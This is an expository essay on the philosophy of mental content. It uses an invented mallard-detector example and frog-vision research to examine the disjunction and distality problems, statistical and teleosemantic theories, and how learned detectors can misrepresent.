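# How training and correction fix the content of a learned concept

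## Learned detectors, content and error

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of mental content explains why a mental state is about one thing and not another, such as why a thought is about ducks and not geese. Franz Brentano revived the question in 1874, and since the late 1970s many philosophers have tried to answer it in terms of causes, biological functions and learning. Concepts learned from examples pose a problem for these accounts. A child, a pigeon or an artificial neural network that has learned to pick out ducks will also respond to some things that are not ducks, and it is hard to say whether those responses are mistakes or the concept was broader than it seemed.

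### Vehicle, content and extension

A learned detector is an internal state that certain things activate because of the learner's past experience. In an animal, it might be the firing of a group of neurons; in an artificial network, it might be a pattern of activity across the units. This physical state is the vehicle, and it is distinct from what it represents, just as the printed word "duck" is distinct from a duck.

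A detector's content is the condition a thing must meet for the detector's response to it to be correct. Its extension is the set of things that meet that condition. Two different contents can have the same extension. Philosophers often illustrate this by supposing that every animal with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" would then be different conditions that pick out the same animals.

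Misrepresentation is a response to something that does not meet the condition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a neural state and its content is "cat", but the target (the philosopher Robert Cummins's word for what a representation is aimed at on a given occasion) is the paper. The paper is outside the extension of "cat", so the response is an error. On this definition, a detector that does not respond to a real cat has not misrepresented anything.

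Indication is a reliable or lawful connection between a state and a condition in the world, such as the connection between smoke and fire. Unlike representation, it cannot be false, so smoke does not indicate fire where there is none. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* shaped much of the debate, defined indication strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) gives a version of his definition in which a state R indicates a condition C when C holds and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one. Indication can be local. If only visitors ever ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell there indicates a visitor, but it stops doing so if squirrels start ringing them too.

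A state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. A state that was true whatever the weather would hardly be about the weather. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober are willing to accept that a few beliefs have contents that are never false, but they reject any theory on which misrepresentation is impossible, because it happens all the time. A theory that explains content in terms of causes or indication must therefore also explain how error is possible.

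### The disjunction problem

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) is the classic statement of how hard that is. The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske and Dennis Stampe had been developing causal theories of representation. Jerry Fodor was sympathetic to these theories. He wanted a condition under which a state R represents a situation S, stated without words like "means" or "believes", and causation looked like the best basis for one. Resemblance, the older candidate, is symmetrical, so it can't explain why a portrait represents its sitter but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait.

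If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be false, because only what actually happens can cause anything.

The natural repair is to say that a state represents what usually causes it, and that stray activations, which Fodor called "wild", are false. But suppose that S usually causes R, and that a different situation, T, occasionally causes it instead. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If correlation determines what a state represents, R represents "S or T", and the T cases no longer count as errors.

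Fodor's paper presents the argument using only letters, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses animals. Dogs activate a certain state, but so do some foxes seen from far away or in poor light. Why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog or fox"? This is called the disjunction problem because logicians call a statement of the form "A or B" a disjunction.

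The problem is hard partly because disjunctive contents are not absurd in themselves. In a 1987 passage that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor asked for a theory that allows for both states whose content really is "A or B" and states whose content is just A but which B sometimes triggers in error. The causal facts can look identical in both cases.

Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, shows how general the difficulty is. Suppose a cat called Graycat sets off someone's dog detector. On a simple causal theory, any reason for calling this an error is a better reason for thinking that we had the content wrong, and that it was "dog or cat" all along, or even "dog or Graycat". One might reply that Graycat is too unreliable a cause to count. Cummins answers that if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, we will always find a situation in which Graycat reliably sets off the detector, namely the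 one that actually occurred. Besides, some errors are regular, as when a person mistakes every shrew for a mouse.

The disjunction problem is slightly wider than the problem of error. Someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought and nobody has made a mistake, but we do not want the thought's content to be "dog or question about Fido". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to distinguish the disjunction problem from the problem of false belief. For a detector that responds to what is in front of it, though, error is the main worry, including for artificial detectors. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the same puzzle about a network's internal "horse" signal that sometimes comes on when no horse is involved.

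### An invented example: the mallard detector

In this invented example, a learner sees only mallards, all on one pond and in daylight, while its detector is forming. These cases are its training set. After training, the learner meets 1,000 things. The detector activates for 80 of the 100 mallards, 12 of the 40 ducks of other species and 8 of the 16 plastic decoys, but for none of the other 844 things. It activates 100 times in all.

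"Mallard", "duck", "duck-looking thing" and "duck or decoy" are all candidates for the content. The table shows how the same behaviour scores under each, assuming that all the ducks and decoys look like ducks and none of the 844 other things do.

| Candidate content | Things that meet it | Correct responses | Misrepresentations | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mallard | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| duck | 140 | 92 | 8 | 48 |
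| duck-looking thing | 156 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| duck or decoy | 156 | 100 | 0 | 56 |

The detector does the same thing in every row, but whether it has made twenty mistakes, eight or none depends on what it represents. We therefore can't work out its content by first counting its mistakes. Nor can we choose the content that gives the fewest misrepresentations and misses in total, because that would be "one of the hundred things that activated it", which gives none of either but is useless as a concept. Cummins sees a similar threat to the simple causal theory. If some cats fail to activate a cat detector, the theory seems to limit the detector's extension to the cats that do activate it.

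The last two rows are the same, but the contents differ. A duck so covered in oil that it no longer looks like a duck is still a "duck or decoy" but not a "duck-looking thing", and the reverse is true of a duck-shaped balloon. The learner has met neither, so no count over its 1,000 encounters can separate the two contents. "Duck or decoy" is a disjunctive content, one that lists the kinds of thing that set the detector off. "Duck-looking thing" is a descriptive content, one that consists of a single general property, possibly with unclear edges. (The label is unrelated to the theory that concepts refer by means of descriptions.) "Duck" and "mallard" are also descriptive in this sense, but they are more ambitious. A modest content stays close to what the learner can tell apart, and an ambitious one goes beyond it. This learner cannot always tell decoys from ducks, since half the decoys set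 the detector off, compared with fewer than a third of the other ducks.

### The duck or its image on the retina

All four candidates assume that the detector represents something on the pond, and that assumption also needs an argument. Light bounces off a mallard and forms an image on the learner's retina, which sets off further activity that activates the detector. The bird and the image both cause the activation, so we need to explain why the detector represents the bird rather than the image. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the bird is the distal (more remote) cause and the image is the proximal (nearer) one.

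Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem, which is about how wide the content is, from the distality problem, which is about how far back along the causal chain it lies. The disjunction problem involves a logical step from "duck" to "duck or decoy", since anything that is a duck is at the same moment a duck or decoy. The distality problem involves a causal step from the duck to the retinal image, which normally takes time. Solving one problem may not solve the other, since we could be certain that the content is something on the pond rather than a retinal image and still not know whether it includes decoys. Roche and Sober also examined 248 theories that use only causes and probabilities. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both.

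Perception is about outside objects, and Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) treats this as a basic fact that any theory has to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object at a distance, or you would not try to walk over and sit on it. It is less clear what simpler creatures represent. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-poor sediment in which they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their content is oxygen-free conditions, but are accurate if it is the direction of the local magnetic field.

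Errors also disappear if the mallard detector represents only a certain pattern on the retina, because a decoy that casts that pattern meets the condition and the learner has made no mistake. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that more recent theories of this family still do not completely solve the problem of error and place content at the wrong distance.

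### Normal conditions and functions

Fodor found two gaps in the proposal that a detector's errors are the activations that happen in abnormal conditions, such as fog or failing light. First, even if the detector means "mallard" in daylight, it might mean "mallard or other duck" at dusk. Second, the proposal needs a way to decide which conditions are normal. For an instrument, we can decide this from its purpose. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero, but nobody takes zero to mean "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know what a voltmeter is for. The diameter of a coin in your pocket varies with both your body temperature and the air temperature, but the coin isn't there to measure anything, so we can't say which temperature it represents and which is a background condition.

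Teleosemantic theories take up this hint and derive a state's content from the function it acquired through evolution or learning. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a detector can likewise have the function of responding to ducks even when a decoy sets it off. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call's content is the circumstance in which that behaviour helps the monkeys survive. The account does not presuppose meaning, because no monkey or engineer need have intended any of this. It does need a definite function, however, and the mallard detector's history does not clearly settle whether it was formed to respond to mallards or to ducks.

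Some of what is unclear about the detector may come from vagueness in the concept itself. Mallards interbreed with other ducks, and a hybrid might be a borderline case, with no evident line between mallards and other ducks. Vagueness differs from indeterminacy, in which the facts leave open which of several contents a representation has. Fodor raised that possibility in a footnote in 1984 and put it aside.

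This leaves three questions about the mallard detector. The first is whether its content is a list of the kinds of thing that activate it or a single property. Dretske appealed to the learning period to fix that content, so the second question is what training contributes to it and what correction can add later. Correction occurs when a teacher or a failed prediction shows that a response was wrong, which changes later responses. The third question is how much of the remaining uncertainty about what the detector represents is due to vagueness.

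## Content as a list of everything the detector responds to

A disjunctive content consists of two or more conditions, and a thing can meet it by meeting any one of them. Things that meet different conditions need not have anything else in common. A decoy meets "duck or decoy" simply by being a decoy, whereas it meets "duck-looking thing" because it shares a shape and colouring with ducks. According to the list view, a learned detector's content is disjunctive and covers everything that activates it, so the mallard detector's content is "duck or decoy".

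### Which things go on the list

"Everything that activates it" could mean the hundred individual things that have activated the detector so far. A mallard that hatches next spring is not on that list, so a response to it would be an error. A list of kinds is more sensible. If that list closes on some date, later responses to mallards are correct and a later response to a goose in fog is an error, but we need a reason for choosing that date. If the list can grow, a goose in fog is added to it, so no response is ever wrong, and the detector's content changes whenever a new kind of thing activates it.

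If we list kinds, we have to decide which ones, because the eighty mallards that activated the detector are also ducks, birds and animals. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) discusses a similar puzzle, which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny named the qua problem. Every sample of gold is also a sample of a chemical element, so pointing at the sample doesn't settle which kind we mean. A supporter of the list view can't reply that we should list the kind the detector is supposed to pick out, because the view was meant to do without any such standard.

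We also have to choose between actual responses and dispositions, meaning everything the detector would respond to if it had the chance. Dispositions have the advantage of covering mallards that the learner will never meet, but they also cover much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions LSD, brain tumours and well-placed microelectrodes as things that might activate someone's representation of a dog. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, suspects that the resulting lists would be "intolerably massive".

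Dispositions can change, too. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) cites an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then changed the task so that a different feature, such as long legs, mattered. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats now responded to long-legged animals. Usher thinks these cells came to represent long-legged animals, because content depends on what a cell responds to now, not on its history. A list of dispositions would change in the same way.

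### The case for the list

The list view is attractive mainly because it needs no hidden standard for sorting correct responses from errors. The detector did exactly the same thing for eight decoys as for eighty mallards. Anyone who thinks it represents mallards has to explain why its responses to the decoys were wrong, whereas the list view doesn't count them as errors.

A learner who picks up a decoy, finds that it is plastic and stops responding to decoys seems to have discovered a mistake. *Conceptual Flux*, which defends the idea of content without misrepresentation, instead describes the learner as having dropped one concept and adopted a new one. On this approach we judge concepts by how useful they are, and "duck or decoy" was less useful than its replacement. The description is coherent, but the learner would say "I thought that was a duck, and I was wrong", and on the list view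 this is false.

The list also seems to fit the behaviour perfectly, but it does so only if we ignore its 56 misses.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we should interpret people, as far as possible, as believing truths. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* rejects this as a rule for attributing beliefs and compares it to over-fitting in statistics. Given fifteen data points, a polynomial with fifteen adjustable parameters can pass through all of them, but scientists expect it to predict new data badly because it has fitted the noise. The Akaike Information Criterion, a standard estimate of how well a model will predict, takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. The polynomial gives the data a probability of 1, so it scores 0 − 15 = −15. If a straight line with an error term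 gives the data a probability of two thirds, it scores −0.4 − 3 = −3.4, which is better. An interpretation on which a creature never makes a mistake might be over-fitted in the same way.

This doesn't help much against the list in the mallard example. Suppose one model gives mallards one activation rate and everything else another, while a second model has separate rates for mallards, other ducks, decoys and everything else. When both are fitted to the 1,000 encounters, the first scores −147.9 and the second −89.6. The second scores much better despite its two extra parameters, because other ducks and decoys activate the detector far too regularly for their effect to be noise. But a model can predict when a detector will activate without identifying what the detector represents. Corroded terminals help to predict when Fodor's voltmeter will read zero, but they aren't part of what a zero reading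 means. Roche and Sober offer the criterion as a way of weighing evidence for hypotheses about content, and leave open what gives a state its content.

### What makes a property disjunctive

The word "or" does not reliably distinguish a list from a single property, though it has served that purpose so far. The classic demonstration is in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. This looks like an artificial list. But call a thing "bleen" if it is blue and examined before that time, or green and not examined before then. A person who grew up with these two words could define "green" as "grue and examined before that time, or bleen and not examined before then", which makes "green" the disjunctive term in that person's vocabulary.

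We could invent the word "duckoy" for anything that is a duck or a decoy, and the list "duck or decoy" would become a single predicate. Conversely, someone with words only for species would have to express "duck" as "mallard or teal or pintail" and so on. If being disjunctive is just a matter of wording, there is no real dispute between the list view and its rivals.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" has a better record than "grue" because people have used it in many successful predictions. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued instead that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words we have for them. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another and tend to behave alike. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in those terms.

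Using Lewis's distinction, we can call a content disjunctive if the things it applies to share no reasonably natural property that sets them apart from everything else. "Duck" is not disjunctive, since ducks share ancestry and anatomy. "Duck or decoy" is much closer to being disjunctive, although decoys do look like ducks. Naturalness comes in degrees, and it isn't obvious how natural a content must be to count as one property.

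Rupert counts as natural kinds whatever kinds the sciences find theoretically useful, leaving aside any science that already deals in mental content. "Every solid object that has ever caused a car windscreen to shatter" is a physical description, but no science has a use for it, so it doesn't pick out a natural kind. This criterion is more definite than Lewis's scale, but it doesn't give a natural kind for every concept that people learn. For example, people have a concept of plastic decoys, which are not a natural kind.

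The word "or" causes another confusion, because it suggests that a creature needs a concept of each thing listed. Roche and Sober point out that "dark object" would remove the frog's error just as well as "fly or pellet", which seems an odd thought to credit to a frog that cannot tell flies from pellets. A creature might have the broader content without having a concept of a fly or a concept of a pellet. Likewise, if the learner has no idea what a decoy is, that may be a good reason to reject the wording "duck or decoy", but "duck-looking thing" requires no concept of a decoy and still makes all hundred responses correct.

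### Two probabilities that rank the candidates differently

Perhaps the statistics of the detector's behaviour can pick out one content. The two obvious probabilities to try are how likely a thing is to fit the content when the detector has activated, and how likely the detector is to activate when a thing fits the content.

| Candidate content | Probability of the content, given activation | Probability of activation, given the content |
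|---|---|---|
| mallard | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| duck | 92/100 = 0.92 | 92/140 = 0.66 |
| duck or decoy | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/156 = 0.64 |

The first probability can never fall when the list gets longer, because anything that fits "duck" also fits "duck or decoy". So if the content is whatever scores highest, the longer list will always do at least as well, which is a numerical version of Fodor's argument.

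The second probability, by contrast, is highest for the narrowest candidate. The detector activated for 80% of the mallards, 30% of the other ducks and 50% of the decoys. The whole list scores 0.64, which is the average of these rates weighted by how many of each there were. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so no list can score higher than the best item on it.

Rupert's best test theory builds on this second probability. It holds that a basic mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Rupert measures efficiency by dividing the number of times members of a kind have caused the term by the number of times they have caused any mental term, so things the learner never noticed don't count. If ten of the twenty missed mallards went unnoticed, the mallards' success rate would be 80/90, or 0.89. The rate can be high even if most activations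 have other causes. Perhaps only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts come from horses, but when a horse makes that person think of anything, "horse" is among the thoughts about 99% of the time.

The theory relies heavily on the restriction to natural kinds. If we call the eight decoys that activated the detector "convincing", then "mallard or convincing decoy" covers 108 things and 88 activations, a rate of 0.81, which is slightly higher than the rate for "mallard". Rupert saw that such lists would become the content if the theory allowed them. One of Rupert's reasons for excluding them is that the project is to explain reference using the kinds that science already recognises, which gives no reason to consider strange lists. Another is that psychologists get better explanations by assuming that natural kind terms refer to uniform kinds. Both are reasonable, but they mean that the responses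 to decoys count as errors because decoys are not a natural kind, and not because of the probabilities alone.

The theory can also assign contents that are too narrow. Suppose that the hundred mallards were fifty drakes and fifty hens, and that the detector activated for every drake but only thirty hens. "Male mallard" now scores 1.00. Rupert discusses a similar case, in which stereotypical tigers might activate "tiger" more reliably than tigers in general. He replies that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind, and that if they were, a cluster of similar scores at the top would put all tigers in the extension anyway. Clusters of this sort also allow some extensions to be truly disjunctive. "Jade", for example, can cover both jadeite and nephrite if the two minerals score about the same and well above everything else. The first part of the reply is harder to apply to drakes, because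 Rupert reluctantly allows a combination of natural kinds, such as female chimpanzees with a particular swelling, to count as a natural kind too. However, he intended the theory for very basic terms, such as an infant's term for "object", and these cases are harder to construct for such terms.

Usher (2001) reaches a similar ranking using information theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*. In this theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. For one state and one class of objects, this is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the probability of activation given the object divided by the overall probability of activation. The mallard detector activates for a tenth of everything it encounters, so "mallard" scores log₂(0.80/0.10) = 3 bits. "Duck" scores 2.72 bits and "duck or decoy" 2.68. The order is the same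 as in the right-hand column of the table because dividing every figure there by the same number and taking the logarithm doesn't change their order.

Usher adds a second condition, which Artiga and Sebastián explain with two brain states, one for dogs and one for mammals in general. Dogs might activate the mammal state very reliably, but a dog is more likely to be present when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is, so only the dog state represents dogs. The condition also helps with a problem that Mariano raises, where the list is made up of representations instead of the things they represent. Horses usually cause "horse" thoughts but occasionally cause "cow" thoughts, and a theory of content has to explain why "horse or cow" isn't the representation of a horse.

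Both theories allow for error, which Usher regards as an ordinary result of noisy categorisation that requires no malfunction. But Artiga and Sebastián argue that the theories don't allow for enough of it. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that a predator's brain state activates for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies. The state seems to represent bees, since the predator would otherwise have no reason to avoid these insects. On Usher's theory it can't, because bees would have to score higher than droneflies and the two are tied. If bees gradually came to look less like typical bees, droneflies would score higher. Similarly, if fifteen of the sixteen decoys had set off the mallard detector, "decoy" would have scored 0.94 and beaten "mallard". These theories therefore can't count a response as a mistake when the wrong thing sets off the detector more reliably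 than the right one, as very good imitations can. Rupert could exclude the decoys, but not the droneflies.

### The search for a better statistic

Roche and Sober examined 248 theories in a systematic search for a statistic that would determine content. Eight of the theories are basic, and they use four kinds of condition, each in two directions. The first condition is that the content is certain given activation, or that activation is certain given the content. The second is that one raises the probability of the other. If this holds in one direction, it holds in both, so two of the eight theories are equivalent. The third chooses the content with the highest probability given activation, or the content that gives activation the highest probability, which are the two measures in the table above. The fourth chooses the content with the largest increase in probability. Roche and Sober made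 the other 240 theories by combining these with "and" or "or".

The tests were lenient. A theory could handle the disjunction problem if it selected "A" over both "B" and "A or B" on at least one possible set of probabilities. It could handle the distality problem if, on at least one such set, it selected the outside object over both the retinal image and some earlier cause. The only basic theories that failed the disjunction problem were the one that requires the content to be certain given activation and the one that chooses the most probable content given activation. The second of these was also the only basic theory that could handle distality. The rest failed because the retinal image comes later in the causal chain than the outside object, and so predicts activation better. Combining theories did not solve this problem.

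Roche and Sober tried several repairs. Neither the correlation coefficient from statistics nor a broader form of mutual information helped with distality. One measure passed both tests. It takes the square of the content's probability given activation and subtracts the square of its ordinary probability. Roche and Sober admit that the formula is odd and that they have no reason to prefer squares to cubes. It also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which A and B each make activation more likely. This happens on the pond, where the formula gives 0.63 for "mallard", 0.83 for "duck" and 0.98 for "duck or decoy". Roche and Sober still think the approach is worth pursuing, since they have ruled out many theories of this kind but far from all.

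### Whether positive correlation leaves room for error

The standard objection to the list view is that a detector can never be wrong if its content includes everything it responds to. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, defend theories that base content on correlation against this objection. Suppose a belief has a certain content exactly when the belief is positively correlated with the truth of that content. The correlation can be far from perfect, so the belief will sometimes occur when its content is false. For example, mallards raise the probability of activation from 0.10 to 0.80, yet twenty of the activations happened without a mallard.

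This shows that such a theory allows for error, but the responses to decoys may not have been errors, because activation also correlates positively with several other candidate contents.

| Candidate content | Probability of activation, given the content | Rise in the probability of the content | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| mallard | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.778 |
| duck | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.749 |
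| decoy | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.170 |
| duck or decoy | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.775 |

All four pass the test, so the detector would have all four contents at once. A response to a decoy would be false as "mallard" and true as "decoy". Even stranger contents can pass. If a hundred of the other things on the pond were swans, "mallard or swan" would cover 200 things and eighty activations, a rate of 0.40. That is well above 0.10, although no swan has ever set off the detector.

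Roche and Sober give an unusual case in which "A" is positively correlated with a state but "A or B" is not. The state occurs about 45% of the time overall and always occurs with A, but it occurs only 15% of the time with B, so B makes it less likely. Decoys, however, make activation more likely. When two things that can't both be true of the same object each correlate positively with activation, the list of the two must as well, because activation raises the list's probability by the sum of the amounts it raises the probability of each item. Positive correlation can therefore exclude "duck or decoy" only if something else is added to the theory.

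We could require the content to have the strongest correlation. If we measure this by the rise in the content's probability, the longest list scores highest. If we use the correlation coefficient, "mallard" scores highest, but only by 0.778 to 0.775. If one more decoy had set off the detector, the figures would have been 0.773 for "mallard" and 0.780 for "duck or decoy". It is hard to believe that a single decoy could turn eight or nine errors into correct responses.

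Sober and colleagues also think that natural selection can lead organisms to form beliefs with the content "A" rather than "A or B". Roche and Sober work out the argument in detail. In a version adapted to the pond, one fox has a single state for "duck or decoy", is never wrong, and bites everything that activates it. A second fox has separate states for "duck" and "decoy", sometimes confuses the two, and bites only what it takes to be a duck. Suppose that a fox gains one unit by biting a duck and loses ten by biting a decoy, and that the second fox is wrong a tenth of the time about each. The second fox does better despite its mistakes, because for each thing the foxes meet, it avoids losing an average of 10 × 0.016 × 0.9 = 0.144 units by leaving decoys alone and misses out on 1 × 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.014 by passing up ducks.

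So having beliefs that are sometimes false can be an advantage. But the argument starts from two foxes whose states already have different contents, and it doesn't explain how the second fox's state came to mean "duck". The practical difference between the foxes is that one bites decoys and the other mostly does not. If the owner of the mallard detector treats decoys exactly like ducks, nothing in these figures makes the detector's eight responses to decoys wrong.

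## Content as a property the cases share

If the mallard detector represented one property that ducks have and decoys lack, its responses to decoys would be errors. Its content would then be descriptive, and everything in its extension would qualify in the same way, by having that property, even if the property had no sharp boundary, as with being tall.

Descriptivism is the theory that a person's concept refers to whatever fits a description the person associates with it. A concept can have a descriptive content, meaning a single property that the cases share, even if descriptivism is false. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that descriptivism is wrong about "water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people in 1700 were already referring to H2O when they used the word, although none of them could have described water as H2O. "Is water" is still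 a descriptive content, because being H2O is a single property. The philosopher Ruth Millikan also rejects descriptivism about concepts, as Burnston (2009) explains in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, but her theory gives a certain state in a frog's brain the content "frog food", which is a single property.

### What the cases might have in common

Ducks have several things in common. They look alike, and they are all useful to a hungry hunter. They also share an ancestry, which makes them a natural kind, and each is fairly close to a typical duck. But these properties don't always occur together. A good decoy looks like a duck and may be closer to the typical duck than a moulting duck is, but it doesn't share the ancestry and isn't edible. A duck with a dangerous disease belongs to the kind but is no use to the hunter. Saying that the detector represents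 "what the cases share" therefore doesn't specify which of these properties it represents.

"Duck-looking thing" is the most modest of these contents. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez arranges such candidates on a scale, from the property that the detector tracks most accurately at the low end to the property that makes responding worthwhile at the high end. In Martínez's example, a creature called Democritus has a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes Democritus eat it. Most of these things are peaches. "Orange round thing" is a low content, "peach" is higher, and "thing that is good for Democritus" is near the top.

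Natural selection does not determine which of these contents the mechanism has, because it acts on the mechanism's total benefit, which is the same whichever content we assign. Suppose the mechanism switches on for 100 orange round things, of which 90 are peaches. Each peach adds one unit of fitness, and each of the other things subtracts half a unit. If we call the mechanism a peach detector, it made 90 correct responses that added 90 units and 10 false alarms that subtracted 5, for a total of 85. If we call it a detector of orange round things, it made 100 correct responses that added an average of 0.85 units each, which also totals 85.

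### What makes a frog snap

Most of the argument about modest and ambitious contents has been about frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, so almost any small moving object can fool it.

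To find out what the eye sends to the brain, Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. They found four groups of fibres. Three responded to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming light respectively. The fourth group, the net convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. A dark square slightly wider than a fibre's field of view had no effect when it entered edge first, but produced a good response when it entered corner first. The fibres did not respond to a moving colour photograph of grass and flowers. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

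Later work showed that toads rely on the brain as well as the eye to recognise prey. No single type of cell in the retina picks out prey, but T5-2 cells come closer. These are neurons in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye, and they respond most strongly to small objects that are longest in their direction of motion, like a crawling worm. Toads respond in much the same way, snapping more at a strip of cardboard as it gets longer in its direction of motion, up to a point, and less as it gets longer across that direction. Damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum makes both the cells and the toads less selective. So when philosophers say that a frog or toad detects something "small, dark and moving", they are using shorthand for a more specific visual pattern.

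### Three rival contents

The same snap can be correct or mistaken depending on which content we give to the state that triggers it.

| What the frog snaps at | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Frog food" | "Fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an edible beetle | correct | correct | error |
| a moving pellet | correct | error | error |
| an experimenter's hand | error | error | error |

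Karen Neander defended "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of the frog's perceptual state in her book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that animals have. Ancestral frogs were sensitive to how their prey looked, but their eyes could not detect that it was nutritious or that it was a fly. Neander also argued that this modest content is the one that explanations of toad vision need. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of the book, identifies two principles behind this argument. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must extract visual content from what reaches the retinas.

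Neander could answer the usual complaint, that snapping at a pellet is surely a mistake, by pointing out that her theory still allows for mistakes, since frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch experimenters' hands and even their own limbs. Martínez's review of *A Mark of the Mental* raises a more serious objection. Neander's theory needs a definite answer to which property the toad is responding to, and causal talk is not that definite. We can reasonably say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look, which would make "bug" the content. Neander might insist that only the properties a toad can discriminate count. But by the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, each step in a chain from bug to light to neuron can lose information about the bug but can't add any, so the neuron carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug.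 If discrimination is what matters, the content seems to be something closer to the retina. Neander rules this out by saying that the content is the thing the toad responds to by means of responding to the light. However, this also allows "bug" as the content, because the toad responds to bugs by means of responding to the light too.

Millikan starts instead with the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system survived because it fed frogs, and it could only feed them if there was food where the frog snapped. It made no difference whether the food was dark or was a fly, so the signal means "frog food". This makes the snap at the pellet an error. It also places the content outside the frog, because frogs were fed by the food itself and not by its image on the retina.

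But a meal did a frog good only if other conditions also held, such as the fly being free of infection and no hungry crow being nearby. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory all of these conditions should be part of the content. Millikan answers that they could be only if the frog's visual system received information about infections and crows, which it does not. Martínez thinks this answer fails because detectors carry information too easily. Male hoverflies, for example, chase passing shadows that may be females. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the shadows are females, most of them fertile, and that the male's detector activates for 80% of females and 5% of everything else. It then activates for 12.5% of shadows overall. The presence of a fertile female raises that to 80%, so the detector carries information about fertile females, although it can't tell them from infertile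 ones. This argument relies on a weaker notion of indication than Dretske's, one that requires only that a property make activation more likely, and not by chance.

Paul Pietroski invented another case against Millikan. The kimu are simple creatures that acquire, by mutation, a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spread only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", yet if you planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to join them. Millikan accepts this result and replies that nutritional value is invisible, so a theory that limited content to what causes a perception could not explain how a tortoise thinks there is food in a certain direction. *How Frogs See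 the World* proposes to settle such disputes by checking each content against the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour. "Frog food" fails that test because it leaves out the visible features that the explanations need and includes being food, which plays no part in them.

"Fly" falls between these two. It names a natural kind, and being a fly explains why the thing is both small and nutritious. But frogs eat many other animals, and it is hard to see what mistake a frog makes when it catches and digests a beetle. Nicholas Agar proposed combining the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others, including Bergman, accept that the facts don't settle which of these contents the frog's state has.

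### Building a kind out of the candidates

Martínez thinks it was a mistake to choose one point on the scale, and proposes to build the content out of all the candidates. The proposal uses Richard Boyd's theory that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For Democritus, the procedure goes as follows.

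1. Take the properties that explain how the detector became established. These include being orange and round, which Democritus can detect, and being nutritious, which is what made eating the things worthwhile. Martínez calls this set the seed.
2. Find the mechanism that kept those properties together in the places where Democritus's ancestors lived. Here it is the reproduction of peaches, since peaches give rise to more peaches.
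3. Add every other property that the same mechanism keeps together with the seed, such as having a certain kind of DNA.
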